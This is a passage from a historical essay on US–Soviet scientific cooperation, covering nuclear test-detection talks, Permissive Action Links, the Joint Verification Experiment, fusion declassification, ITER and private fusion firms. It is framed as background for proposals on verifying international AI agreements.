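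It did renew the agreements on atomic energy and housing, and approved the renewal of an arrangement between the National Bureau of Standards and the Soviet Academy. Soviet engineers developed the Apollo–Soyuz docking mechanism further, and in 1995 the Space Shuttle used a version of it to dock with the Russian station Mir.

Supporters and critics of the exchanges drew different lessons. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, thought détente had led political leaders to approve too much cooperation, and that they should be free to withdraw it. It wanted a bipartisan committee, helped by Soviet scientists who had emigrated, to assess the security risk of every new exchange, but it still thought some American presence in the Soviet Union was worthwhile. Thomas-Noone emphasises that scientific contact helped build the technical understanding behind arms control, though he thinks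 American superiority made the security risk easier to accept.

Handler had hoped that scientists would eventually move between laboratories of their choice without formal agreements. That would have made research less dependent on summits, but only if the Soviet state had let its scientists travel. The academies resumed a formal programme under Gorbachev. Mervis reports in *U.S. Academy Encouraged By New Pact With Soviets* that they replaced a two-year agreement with a nearly identical one lasting five years. The American side hoped the new agreement would produce a better exchange of scientists.

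## Research on weapon safety and test detection, 1958–1988

American and Soviet officials kept nuclear weapons out of the 1972 science agreements, but scientists from the two sides did work on weapons problems in a few other cases. They studied how to detect nuclear tests from a distance, and Americans described to the Soviet side a way to stop anyone from firing a weapon without permission. Writers on AI cite these cases at least as often as the IGY, especially when they propose joint research on verifying AI agreements.

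### The Geneva Conference of Experts

From 1946 the United States refused any nuclear arms agreement without inspection, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons first. In 1957 both suggested a halt to testing as a smaller first step. Barth recounts in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that American negotiators wanted scientists to design the controls, but Khrushchev rejected this as a delaying tactic. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests. According to the National Security Archive, this put Washington under great political pressure. Eisenhower proposed technical talks in April, and Khrushchev accepted a month later.

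Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, found that Eisenhower had acted only on the advice of his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. The proposal responded to the Soviet move, but the government had not fully considered its possible consequences.

The conference ran in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Experts from the United States, Britain, France and Canada met delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. They had to decide which methods could detect violations of a test ban and what control system those methods would require. Dulles told reporters that the American scientists would need no political guidance. The Soviet delegates spent the first two days trying to get the West to promise that testing would end if the conference succeeded. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account written for the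 CIA, they then asked for a day's delay and dropped the demand.

The experts agreed on four main methods: recording pressure waves in air or water, recording radio pulses, recording seismic waves, and collecting radioactive debris with aircraft and at ground posts. Underground tests were the hardest to identify, because the debris stays buried and the shock resembles a small earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so every station should first record a push away from the source. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and some stations first record a pull. To tell the two apart this way, the experts wanted at least five well-placed stations to receive a clear first movement. They had data from only one underground nuclear test, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion called Rainier.

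The number of stations depended on the smallest explosion the system had to identify. The Western delegates calculated that identifying one-kiloton explosions would take about 650 stations worldwide, while the Soviet side proposed 100. The Western side then suggested a limit of five kilotons, for which it wanted 160 to 170 stations and the Soviet side wanted 130. The Soviet delegates accepted the Western figure. Each station would have about 30 specialists plus support staff, and 15 to 20 stations would be on Soviet territory.

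Even this network would leave 20 to 100 seismic events a year that might be explosions of five kilotons or more. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, either side might therefore suspect a violation two to eight times a month. The experts recommended sending inspectors to such sites, where they might have to drill hundreds of feet for proof.

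Fear of spying affected the technical arguments. Soviet delegates insisted for weeks that ground posts could collect enough debris, because they did not want foreign aircraft overhead. They eventually agreed that a country's own aircraft could fly over its territory with foreign observers on board. They never accepted the Western case for using radio instruments to detect explosions at high altitude, which Scoville attributes to fear that the instruments could be used to gather intelligence. Many American delegates had arrived believing that the Soviet Union planned to keep testing in secret, but Scoville reports that the Western representatives who discussed this changed their views, since a country planning to cheat would not have pressed for a system sensitive enough to catch one-kiloton tests.

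### New data and the end of the agreement

On 22 August Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban on the basis of the experts' report. Time's *Who called the Geneva test-ban conference?* notes that he had previously refused to discuss a test ban except as part of a larger disarmament package. Talks opened on 31 October.

That same month the United States finished a test series, Hardtack II, with seven underground explosions. Five produced useful seismic records. In January 1959 American diplomats reported that small underground tests would be considerably harder to detect and identify than the experts had thought. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data, but in November they sent seismologists to another meeting, Technical Working Group 2.

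The two delegations began with the same explosions and reached different formulas for seismic magnitude *M*, the size of the shock, at a given yield *Y* in kilotons:

- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The two magnitude estimates for a 20-kiloton explosion are close, at about 4.95 and 5.07. For one kiloton they are 3.65 and 4.2, and small differences matter at that size because weak earthquakes are so common. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now put the number at 25,000, and the Soviet side eventually put it at 3,000. The Soviet seismologist Yuri Riznichenko had excluded readings taken between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosions because he considered magnitudes unreliable in that zone. The American seismologist Carl Romney said there was no scientific reason to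 leave them out.

The Americans also introduced a theory that a nuclear test could be concealed by firing the bomb in a large enough underground cavity. The pressure on the rock would be much lower, and the seismic signal could shrink by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion might look like one kiloton. Soviet scientists rejected the theory, and one suggested that a cavity might strengthen the signal. The Americans were right about the principle, but a 1966 test in a Mississippi salt cavity reduced the signal by a factor of only about 70.

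Politics alone does not explain the American position. Hans Bethe, who strongly supported arms control, defended the concealment theory alongside Albert Latter, who opposed a test ban. Barth nevertheless found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. He found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that the Americans had instructions to stress disagreement. The data were uncertain enough to allow both interpretations.

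The delegations also disagreed about the status of the 1958 report. The Soviet chairman, Yevgeny Fedorov, treated it as binding, while the Americans thought new measurements required revising it. In 1958 Soviet experts had accepted an analysis of more than 200 observations that contradicted their own estimates of how far pressure waves could be detected. By late 1959, accepting new data would have weakened the basis of the treaty they wanted, which probably made them harder to persuade.

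Later research made detection easier again. Scientists in the American Vela programme reduced the estimated number of larger unidentified events in the Soviet Union from between 60 and 100 a year to between 10 and 15. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a simpler system in which countries would run most of the stations themselves under international supervision, but they still wanted inspections. Khrushchev offered two or three a year that December, and the Americans came down to seven, but neither side would move further. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

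### Permissive Action Links

While the test-ban talks continued, the United States was fitting locks to some of its nuclear weapons. These locks, called Permissive Action Links, prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the correct code. Early versions were simple mechanical or electromechanical devices. Members of Congress had visited NATO bases in Europe and worried that only a few American guards stood between allied forces and American weapons. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered the locks for nuclear weapons in Europe.

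The United States had reasons to tell the Soviet Union about its weapon locks. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been as dangerous for Americans as an ordered one, and a lock did not make a bomb more powerful. The Soviet government was also anxious about West German access to nuclear weapons, so it might find news of the American locks reassuring.

Accounts differ on how much Americans handed over. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) says the United States "shared technology", while Bucknall and colleagues write of "basic designs". Neither describes anyone handing over a lock or a circuit diagram. In the clearest known disclosure, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in December 1962. Bucknall and colleagues also say that early locks were simple enough to explain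 without revealing sensitive information about weapons. This supports the more modest claim that Americans shared the idea and its general principle, and left Soviet engineers to build their own locks.

The case is therefore weak evidence that a government will give working safety equipment to a rival. It does show why even explaining such equipment can be controversial. According to RAND, American officials later withheld the technology from Pakistan because they feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. The Soviet Union already had a large arsenal on alert in the 1960s, so this danger may have seemed less important in its case. RAND also credits earlier contact between American and Soviet experts with making the exchange possible.

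### The Group of Scientific Experts

The failure of the 1958 plan led Sweden to look for an existing network. Its delegate Alva Myrdal told the disarmament conference in Geneva in 1962 that about 800 seismic stations were operating worldwide and that about half had taken part in the IGY. Sixty-five countries had reported a French underground test to an American agency within six weeks. Myrdal argued that scientists would take little interest in stations built only to police a ban, but would willingly help if they could continue their normal research. Western governments doubted that existing stations were good enough or well enough placed. In 1958 their experts had also rejected a Soviet proposal to rely on such stations, because a country could falsify its own records.

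In 1976 the Geneva conference adopted another Swedish proposal and set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design an international exchange of seismic data. The group did not negotiate a ban, and it left each government to judge from the pooled data whether a particular event was a test. Governments could therefore take part without changing their policies.

The group tested its design in three large trials. In 1984, while American and Soviet talks on nuclear missiles were suspended, stations in 37 countries sent basic readings, such as a wave's arrival time and strength, over the WMO's weather circuits. In the second trial, in 1991, participants also exchanged waveforms, the full records of ground motion, so analysts in one country could check another's readings. In the third, which began in 1995, a single experimental data centre near Washington combined the results.

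The trials gave negotiators a working model for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Its monitoring system includes 170 seismic stations, about the number the experts had proposed in 1958, and networks that detect sound in the air and oceans and radioactivity in the air. Host countries usually run the stations and send the data to a centre in Vienna. The system operates even though several countries whose ratification the treaty requires have not ratified it. Unlike the experts of 1958, who had been asked to certify a system that nobody had built, the 1976 group had twenty years to improve its design through trials.

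### Seismometers near the Soviet test site

In August 1985 the Soviet Union again stopped testing, but the United States did not. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy to set up seismic stations near each country's main test site. Thomas Cochran led the American side, and Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy, was his main Soviet partner. That July, seismologists from American universities began recording in Kazakhstan, within a few hundred kilometres of the Semipalatinsk site.

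Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, explains that scientists had more influence in Moscow because Soviet leaders respected them and gave them privileged access, while American scientists had to compete with other groups for their government's attention. In this case the American group did not need its government to adopt the plan, but it still needed official permission to travel and export equipment. Evangelista counts Soviet acceptance of intrusive inspections among the successes, or partial successes, of unofficial cooperation. The stations showed that Moscow would let foreigners bring instruments near a secret site, but Soviet delegates had already accepted inspection in principle in 1958.

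When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it also limited the data by requiring the American seismologists to switch off their instruments during tests. They could still record earthquakes, background noise and chemical explosions that Soviet engineers set off for calibration. These records helped show how well seismic waves travelled through the region, and so how small an explosion such stations might detect.

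### The Joint Verification Experiment

The two governments used official teams to settle a related dispute. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. The dispute arose partly from geology. Old, cold rock under Kazakhstan transmits seismic waves better than the hotter rock under Nevada, so a formula based on American tests can overestimate Soviet yields.

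In May 1988 the two governments agreed that each would measure an explosion at the other's site. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Americans ran a cable down a hole near the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable from the bottom up, and electrical pulses showed how quickly the cable shortened. A larger explosion drives a faster shock, so the measurement gives the yield without relying on distant seismic stations. Soviet scientists used their own version of this method, and both sides also took seismic measurements.

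Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping progress on arms control. The timing supports this claim, because the two countries signed new verification rules for the 1974 treaty in June 1990 and the treaty came into force that December. But formal talks on those rules had started in November 1987, so the experiment tested methods that governments already wanted to negotiate.

The experiment also required each side to reveal some weapons data, including the yields of a few earlier tests, but neither revealed how its bombs worked. A cable or seismometer outside a bomb can measure the energy it releases without showing how its parts are arranged. A cable close to a bomb could also pick up electrical signals from the weapon, so the 1990 rules let the host country install devices to block them. Over thirty years the rivals shared detection methods, instruments and selected measurements,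 but kept their weapon designs secret.

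## Fusion research from secrecy to ITER, 1956 to today

Soviet and American scientists could share seismometers because the instruments revealed little about bombs. Fusion research, by contrast, developed alongside the hydrogen bomb around 1950, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all kept it secret. By 1959 they had declassified most of it, and less than fifty years later Russia and the United States agreed to build a reactor with five other partners.

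Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. The easiest reaction to start uses deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and produces helium and a fast neutron. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at great speed, which in a reactor means a temperature above 100 million °C. Gas this hot is a plasma, in which electrons have separated from nuclei, and it cools if it touches a wall. A strong magnetic field can hold it away from the wall, because charged particles spiral tightly around field lines. Bending the field into a ring leaves no open ends for the plasma to leak from, but the field is then stronger on the inner side, which makes particles drift towards the wall. Soviet physicists developed the tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that drives a large electric current through the plasma. The current twists the field lines, which cancels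 most of this drift. The stellarator, an American invention, twists them with external coils.

### Neutrons and bomb material

Governments kept fusion research secret because fast neutrons from a reactor can turn uranium into plutonium and lithium into tritium, both bomb materials. Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov (2001), in *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion*, describe a reactor that Andrei Sakharov designed on paper in 1951, with a ring of plasma 24 metres across. He calculated that it could make up to 100 grams of tritium a day, or 80 times as much uranium-233, which can also fuel a bomb. They conclude that the prospect of bomb material persuaded the Soviet government to fund the work.

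A false report from Argentina also spurred Soviet and American fusion research. On 25 March 1951 President Juan Perón announced that a German physicist, Ronald Richter, had achieved controlled fusion in a secret laboratory. A Soviet minister burst into Igor Kurchatov's office with a magazine carrying the story. Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet nuclear programme, already had a fusion proposal waiting for approval, and Stalin signed the full resolution on 5 May. In the United States, the same news led the Princeton astronomer Lyman Spitzer to invent the stellarator, and he had a government contract by July.

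In Britain, John Cockcroft, director of the atomic research centre at Harwell, pressed for secrecy because fusion might breed plutonium. According to *Fusion research in the UK 1945-1960*, the question of secrecy became urgent when the authorities arrested Klaus Fuchs, a Harwell physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union and knew all about the fusion work. In May 1950 a senior official still described the work as not secret, but within weeks the authorities classified two reports by Peter Thonemann and a colleague. Thonemann, who had begun his fusion experiments at Oxford, objected to secrecy for any but commercial reasons. The authorities released one of the reports later that summer.

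Soviet precautions went further. Shafranov, who joined the programme in 1952, recalls that even top-secret reports used "goo" for plasma, "altitude" for temperature and "jet" for the magnetic field. B. I. Davydov, a leading theorist, lost his job because he knew someone who had emigrated.

### Kurchatov's lecture at Harwell

By 1955 the Soviet programme had made little progress. Its plasmas rarely passed 30 electronvolts (about 350,000 °C), and a reactor needs temperatures some 300 times higher. Kurchatov decided that the work needed more people and ideas. He began with a conference for scientists from across the Soviet Union. It was still classified, but it brought in many who had never heard of the project.

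In April 1956 Kurchatov sailed to Britain on a Soviet cruiser with Khrushchev and the premier, Nikolai Bulganin. On 26 April he lectured at Harwell on experiments that drove large currents through deuterium gas. He presented equations and high-speed photographs, and admitted that the team could not yet explain many of the results. A Soviet journal published the lecture as Kurchatov (1956), *The possibility of producing thermonuclear reactions in a gaseous discharge*. According to ITER's *60 years ago*, the 300 Harwell physicists in the audience found that Soviet scientists had been working along much the same lines as the British and Americans. Some Western officials, especially in Washington, suspected the lecture was a trick to get naive physicists to reveal secrets.

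The lecture put pressure on Western governments, but they did not respond at once. Hansard (1956) records that an MP asked the British government on 2 May whether it could now publish equivalent information. Two weeks later, it records, the minister R. A. Butler told another MP that the lecture did not require "any special acceleration" in releasing secrets. In the United States, Time reported that Edward Teller, the leading authority on hydrogen bombs, had given a public paper on fusion just after a secret conference of 350 people working on Project Sherwood, the American programme.

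The Atomic Energy Commission, the US agency that ran both weapons and civilian nuclear research, debated declassification that September. Commissioner Harold Vance argued that it would bring in more scientists and so raise the chance of a major discovery. Willard Libby thought the commission could publish the basic science and still protect the technology. He compared fusion with gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium whose theory the government had published in 1945. Lewis Strauss, the chairman, drew the opposite lesson, because the published theory had probably helped the Russians build their own plants. The commission voted three to one, with Strauss against, to prepare joint rules with Britain.

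The United States declassified its fusion research in stages. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2001) lists what was released each year. In 1955 the public could know only that the programme existed and where the work took place. In 1957, according to the same list, the commission released general plasma theory and older experiments, but held back any heating method that represented "a significant step on the road" to a reactor.

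Partial secrecy did not prevent mistakes. In January 1958 British scientists wrongly announced that ZETA, a large ring-shaped machine at Harwell, had reached 300 electronvolts, and the claim made headlines around the world. Shafranov and another theorist had to work out what ZETA was from newspaper reports, and mistakenly concluded that it resembled a tokamak. Their analysis later helped in the design of the T-3 tokamak.

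On 30 August 1958, just before a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, the United States and Britain announced the complete declassification of their controlled-fusion programmes. Soviet papers appeared in four volumes. Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet experiments, called the conference "a fair of ideas". Scientists there found that Americans and Russians had independently invented a straight device with stronger magnetic fields at its ends to reflect particles.

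### Why governments could publish

Magnetic fusion was far from being a weapon. The plasma in a tokamak is hundreds of thousands of times thinner than air, so it can't explode like a bomb. Fusion's military use would have been to breed bomb material, but by 1958 the nuclear powers already had ordinary reactors that did this. Fusion was also far from commercial use, so nobody had a working reactor design to protect and no company stood to lose sales. Vance's argument was persuasive because fusion research was failing, and each country needed other people's ideas more than it needed to guard its own.

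Another kind of fusion stayed secret because it failed the first of these tests. In inertial fusion, lasers or other beams compress a tiny pellet of fuel so quickly that it burns before it flies apart. This involves some of the same physics as a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Classification Bulletin WNP-36* (1970) made the confinement of plasma by electromagnetic fields alone unclassified, but calculations or experiments that used lasers to compress materials tenfold or more, in a sphere or cylinder, were secret.

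The United States lifted part of this secrecy in December 1993. Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reports that researchers in Japan, Germany and elsewhere had been publishing results, many of which repeated earlier work that American scientists could not release. Secrecy had therefore lost much of its value by then. Details that bear directly on weapon design remain classified.

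Soviet openness about magnetic fusion had limits. In 1961 Mikhail Ioffe reported a way to stabilise plasma in a straight magnetic trap, and American physicists helped him win a prize. He was ordered to refuse it, which soured his relations with colleagues abroad.

### A British laser in Moscow, 1969

After Geneva, Kurchatov wanted to convert the unfinished T-3 into a stellarator, the design that had drawn the most attention at the conference. Shafranov and a colleague compared the two designs for him, and T-3 remained a tokamak. They argued that a tokamak had a wider chamber for the same length, so the walls would disturb the plasma less, and that its larger current would heat the plasma better.

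In August 1968, fusion scientists met near Novosibirsk at a conference that ITER's *August 1968* calls the "Plasma Olympics". The Soviet team reported that electrons in its T-3 tokamak had reached nearly 1,000 electronvolts, or over 10 million °C. Energy Encyclopedia's *Tokamak Invention* puts T-3's confinement time at 10 to 20 milliseconds, much longer than in other magnetic machines of the period.

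Many Western physicists doubted the result, and after ZETA they were unlikely to accept a startling temperature on trust. Most of their own machines leaked plasma at a rate known as Bohm diffusion, so fast that a working reactor would have to be enormous, but the Soviet team said T-3 leaked more slowly. The team had also inferred the temperature partly from the plasma's effect on the magnetic field. That effect depends on the plasma's total energy, so a small number of extremely fast electrons might have made the plasma seem hotter than it was.

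Artsimovich invited physicists from Culham, the British fusion laboratory, to bring their own instrument to Moscow. ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* explains that the Soviet team could have its numbers confirmed, and the British would have a spectacular machine on which to test a method they had been developing for five years. By December 1968 the UK Atomic Energy Authority had chosen Nicol Peacock, Peter Wilcock, Mike Forrest and Derek Robinson. UKAEA's *Mission to Moscow* says five scientists made the trip. They took about five tons of equipment to the Kurchatov Institute, which also housed the Soviet bomb programme.

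The method, Thomson scattering, uses a laser beam of a single wavelength. Electrons in the plasma scatter a little of the light. An electron moving towards the detector shortens the wavelength, and one moving away lengthens it, so the scattered light spreads over a band. Hotter electrons move faster, so the band widens with the square root of the temperature and is about three times as wide at 1,000 electronvolts as at 100. The amount of scattered light gives the density. The measurement is difficult because, at T-3's density, each centimetre of plasma scatters only about one in 75 billion of the laser's photons, and the detector has to pick these out from the plasma's own glow.

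Another problem was that the floor at T-3 shook, because huge flywheel generators powered the machine and the sand beneath the concrete had sunk. ITER's *Science collaboration in the time of the Cold War* dates the breakthrough to 22 July 1969, when Robinson noted in his book that the signal indicated a temperature of 1,000 electronvolts. That November the team published *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969) in *Nature*. They had measured temperatures from 100 to 1,000 electronvolts at densities of 10 to 30 trillion electrons per cubic centimetre. Their results agreed with those from other methods wherever the two could be compared directly.

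The measurement settled the dispute because the visitors owned the instrument, knew its faults and had no stake in the tokamak. The laser also sampled the bulk of the electrons, so a few fast ones could not explain the result. Princeton, the home of the stellarator, converted its main machine into a tokamak within a year. Shafranov recalls that laboratories in America and Europe closed other lines of research, and tokamaks became an international field in 1970. Laboratories changed their plans because they believed the measurement, without a committee setting the priority.

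### From exchanges to a paper reactor

In June 1973, a year after the Moscow summit, Nixon and Brezhnev signed an agreement on the peaceful uses of atomic energy that made fusion part of official US–Soviet cooperation. It also covered fast breeder reactors and research on the fundamental properties of matter. Fusion scientists from the two countries already knew one another and wanted to compare results from similar machines. In 1975 the Soviet Union started T-10 and Princeton started a tokamak of the same generation. The Princeton machine reached a temperature of 7,000 to 8,000 electronvolts in 1978.

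In 1978 Evgeny Velikhov, by then the leading figure in Soviet fusion, proposed that countries design the next machine together through the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna. The Soviet Union, the United States, Japan and the European Community began the International Tokamak Reactor study, INTOR, the following year. Each party's home team worked on the same questions, and the specialists met in Vienna for weeks at a time to compare answers. They sketched a machine with a plasma ring about 10 metres across and a power of about 600 megawatts, and listed the research each part would require.

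INTOR was therefore a shared research agenda that four teams worked on in parallel. Because they calculated the same quantities, they could see early where their assumptions differed. The study continued through the 1980s, although the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had stopped much other cooperation. It was cheap and multilateral, and nobody had to give anyone else hardware. But it had no money to build anything, and the United States, Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union each spent their fusion budgets on a large tokamak of their own.

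### The Geneva summit and the Pentagon

The next machine would cost several billion dollars, and no party was eager to pay for it alone. Velikhov, now an adviser to Gorbachev, argued for building it jointly. Gorbachev raised the idea with the French president, François Mitterrand, in October 1985 and with Reagan in Geneva the next month. Reagan and Gorbachev disagreed about missile defence, the main subject of the summit, but in their joint statement of 21 November they agreed to advocate "the widest practicable development of international cooperation" in fusion.

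The statement did not mention a reactor or assign any money. The Department of Energy and the State Department wanted to pursue it, but Pentagon officials objected. Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense who led the campaign against technology exports to the Soviet bloc, was among the strongest opponents. Magnetic fusion was no longer secret, but a reactor would require advanced superconducting magnets, robotics, electronics and computing. Officials feared that Soviet engineers would learn how to make them. Critics of the 1970s exchanges had raised the same worry.

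The compromise was to design a reactor without committing anyone to build it. Europe and Japan would take part as full partners, and the work would take place in West Germany under the International Atomic Energy Agency. These terms kept most of the sensitive manufacturing knowledge at home. They also postponed decisions about who would pay for the reactor, who would host it and which parts each partner would make.

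The conceptual design phase ran from April 1988 to December 1990. Teams from the four parties met at Garching, near Munich, for several months a year and did the rest of the work in their own laboratories, much as they had for INTOR. In July 1992 the parties, with Russia now in place of the Soviet Union, signed an agreement on detailed engineering design.

### Three design centres and an American exit

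The engineering phase divided one central design team among San Diego, Garching and Naka in Japan, and put the governing council's official seat in Moscow. This gave every party a share of the project, but it separated engineers whose parts had to fit together, in some cases by nine or more time zones. Laboratories also built full-size or nearly full-size samples of the hardest components, including magnets and a section of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that holds the plasma.

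The ITER partners finished a design in 1998 for a reactor that would have produced 1,500 megawatts and cost about $6 billion in 1989 prices. None of them offered to build it. Congress had cut the American fusion budget by about a third in 1995, and in 1996 two American physicists calculated that turbulence would keep the reactor well below its planned performance. Congress then ended American participation, and the United States had left by 1999. The project had begun as a gesture between superpowers, and after the Cold War American legislators cared less about that purpose than about the cost.

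Europe, Japan and Russia carried on and redesigned the machine to cost about half as much. The new design had a plasma ring 12.4 metres across and would produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. The United States returned in January 2003, and China joined at about the same time. South Korea followed that year and India in December 2005. The project had continued through the American absence of about four years because the others already had a design, a team and tested components.

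### Cadarache or Rokkasho

Choosing a site after the redesign took longer than expected. By late 2003 the remaining candidates were Cadarache in southern France, proposed by Europe, and Rokkasho in northern Japan. The United States and South Korea supported Japan, while Russia and China supported France. Many Europeans saw the American position as punishment for France's opposition to the invasion of Iraq that year, though American officials said they had based their choice on the sites themselves.

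The six parties agreed in Moscow on 28 June 2005 to build the reactor at Cadarache. In return, Japan received a larger share of staff posts and orders than its contribution justified, European support for a Japanese director-general, and a joint research programme with Europe. That programme included JT-60SA, which opened in Japan in late 2023. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire : les startups privées sont-elles en train de doubler ITER ?*, it was the largest fusion device in operation in early 2026.

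The seven members signed the ITER agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006, exactly 21 years after the Geneva statement. Europe pays about 45 percent of the construction cost and each of the other six about 9 percent. No member could withdraw for the first ten years, and Europe, as host, cannot withdraw at all. A member that leaves later still owes its share of the construction cost. These terms made leaving ITER much harder than letting the US–Soviet agreements of 1972 lapse.

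### Dividing one machine among seven members

ITER members make about nine-tenths of their contributions as finished components instead of cash. Each member has an agency that buys the parts from domestic companies and delivers them to Cadarache. Governments could tell voters that most of the money would be spent at home.

ITER's members also wanted their companies to learn the difficult technologies, so the agreement often divides the work on one component among several suppliers. Six of the seven members made superconducting cable for the large D-shaped coils around the plasma. Europe and Japan then wound the coils. South Korea made four of the vacuum vessel's nine sectors and Europe made five. Every additional supplier needed its own tools, trials and inspections, and parts from different continents had to match to within millimetres.

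The agreement's rules on intellectual property serve the same purpose. Members must license inventions made for ITER to one another, free of charge for publicly funded fusion research and on fair terms for commercial fusion. A member can protect confidential information and previous inventions, but must generally license what the others need to build and operate the machine. A country that pays about an eleventh of the cost can therefore learn from the whole reactor. This also discourages leaving, because a departing member would have paid for knowledge that the others would go on gaining.

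This arrangement made design changes difficult because the central organisation was responsible for the machine but did not control most of the contracts. A change to one part could require several agencies to renegotiate with their suppliers, and each agency had its own budget to protect. An outside review in 2013 severely criticised the management. Reforms from 2015 gave the director-general more authority and a reserve fund to pay for changes.

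In-kind supply also made the schedule depend on the slowest factory. In late 2021 tests found leaks in the thermal shield, the cooled panels that protect the magnets from heat. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*, a Turkish newspaper report, attributes the cracks to chlorine left over from silver-plating, combined with stress from bending and welding the pipes. ITER decided to replace about 23 kilometres of piping, and workers had to lift an installed section of the reactor back out of its pit. Engineers also had to repair out-of-tolerance edges on some vacuum vessel sectors before they could weld the sectors together. A national project could have made the same errors, but at ITER a dispute over a defect involved an international organisation, a domestic agency and the agency's contractors.

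### ITER in 2026

Assembly has recently gone well. In July 2026 workers lowered the sixth of nine sector modules into the pit, almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Each module combines a vacuum vessel sector with two large coils and thermal shield panels. The sixth weighed about 1,100 tonnes and took 30 hours to lift into place. On 5 October, World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reported that Europe had delivered its last sector, which Ansaldo Nucleare, Westinghouse and Walter Tosto built with the European agency.

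That sector took 16 years to make, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*, a Ukrainian report based on ITER's newsletter. The five European sectors took more than 2 million hours of work and 750 kilometres of weld passes, and at least 15 companies took part. ITER hopes to install the last module in mid-2027, instead of December.

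ITER revised its schedule in 2024. The 2016 plan was to produce a first plasma in 2025, reach full magnetic energy in 2033 and begin using deuterium and tritium in 2035. Those dates are now 2034, 2036 and 2039. The final stage is delayed less than the first plasma because the 2025 plasma would have been a brief test in an unfinished machine. The new plan skips that test and starts with a more complete reactor. Estimates of the total delay vary with the starting point. Techniques de l'Ingénieur says eight years, while Sözcü counts about 18, because in 2006 the members expected a first plasma in 2016.

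The 2024 revision added about €5 billion to ITER's estimated cost, as much as the entire construction estimate in 2006. Outside estimates of the total now exceed €20 billion. Nobody can give an exact figure, because members pay for their own components in their own currencies and do not publish comparable accounts.

Russia has remained a member of ITER since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. That November it shipped a ring-shaped magnet coil from St Petersburg, which reached Cadarache early the next year. The ITER agreement has no procedure for expelling a member, and replacing the Russian parts would have taken years. CERN, by contrast, let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire in November 2024, although it kept its link with the institute at Dubna. Russia was not a member of CERN, and the laboratory could operate without it.

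ITER's supporters can point to a laboratory where Americans, Russians, Chinese and Europeans have kept working to one design through a war and several trade disputes. Its critics can point out that it will start operating 49 years after the Geneva summit, if it keeps to the current schedule. Both are right, partly because giving every member factories, patents and a share of the hardest parts made the project hard to leave and slow to build. The division of work does not explain all the delay, because the members spent seven years, from 1998 to 2005, without a site, and much of that time without the United States, before ordering any parts.

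### Private fusion firms

The long wait has left room for private companies. Techniques de l'Ingénieur cites an International Atomic Energy Agency database that listed 116 public and 66 private fusion projects in February 2026. Of the private projects, 35 were in the United States, 15 in Europe, 7 in China and 4 in Japan.

Some of these firms rely on superconductors that were not available in large quantities when ITER's engineers chose its magnets. For a tokamak of a given shape and stability, the fusion power from each cubic metre of plasma rises with roughly the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field gives about 16 times the power. A machine with stronger magnets can therefore be much smaller. ITER could not easily change its magnets, because six members had already divided the work of making the cable.

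Private fusion firms have commercial reasons for secrecy that the physicists of 1958 did not have. Their investors expect to profit from the designs, and a rival could copy a magnet or heating method that worked. Firms differ in how much they publish. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of MIT, worked with academic physicists to publish the scientific basis of its tokamak in 2020 but protects its magnet technology. Helion Energy announced in February 2026 that it had produced measurable fusion with deuterium and tritium and reached 150 million °C, but it has published far less of its data in scientific journals than a public laboratory would.

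Private fusion companies don't have to invite outsiders to bring their own instruments, as Artsimovich did in 1968, though some may do so to persuade investors or regulators. At a workshop in May 2024, ITER offered to share with private firms its experience of building a reactor. The firms can use that experience, and six decades of published tokamak research, without publishing their own results in return.

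## Attempts at a shared AI safety agenda, 2023–2026

A few companies were already building the most capable AI systems when governments first met to discuss research on their safety, at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. In magnetic fusion, by contrast, physicists had published most of the science before private companies took much interest in it.

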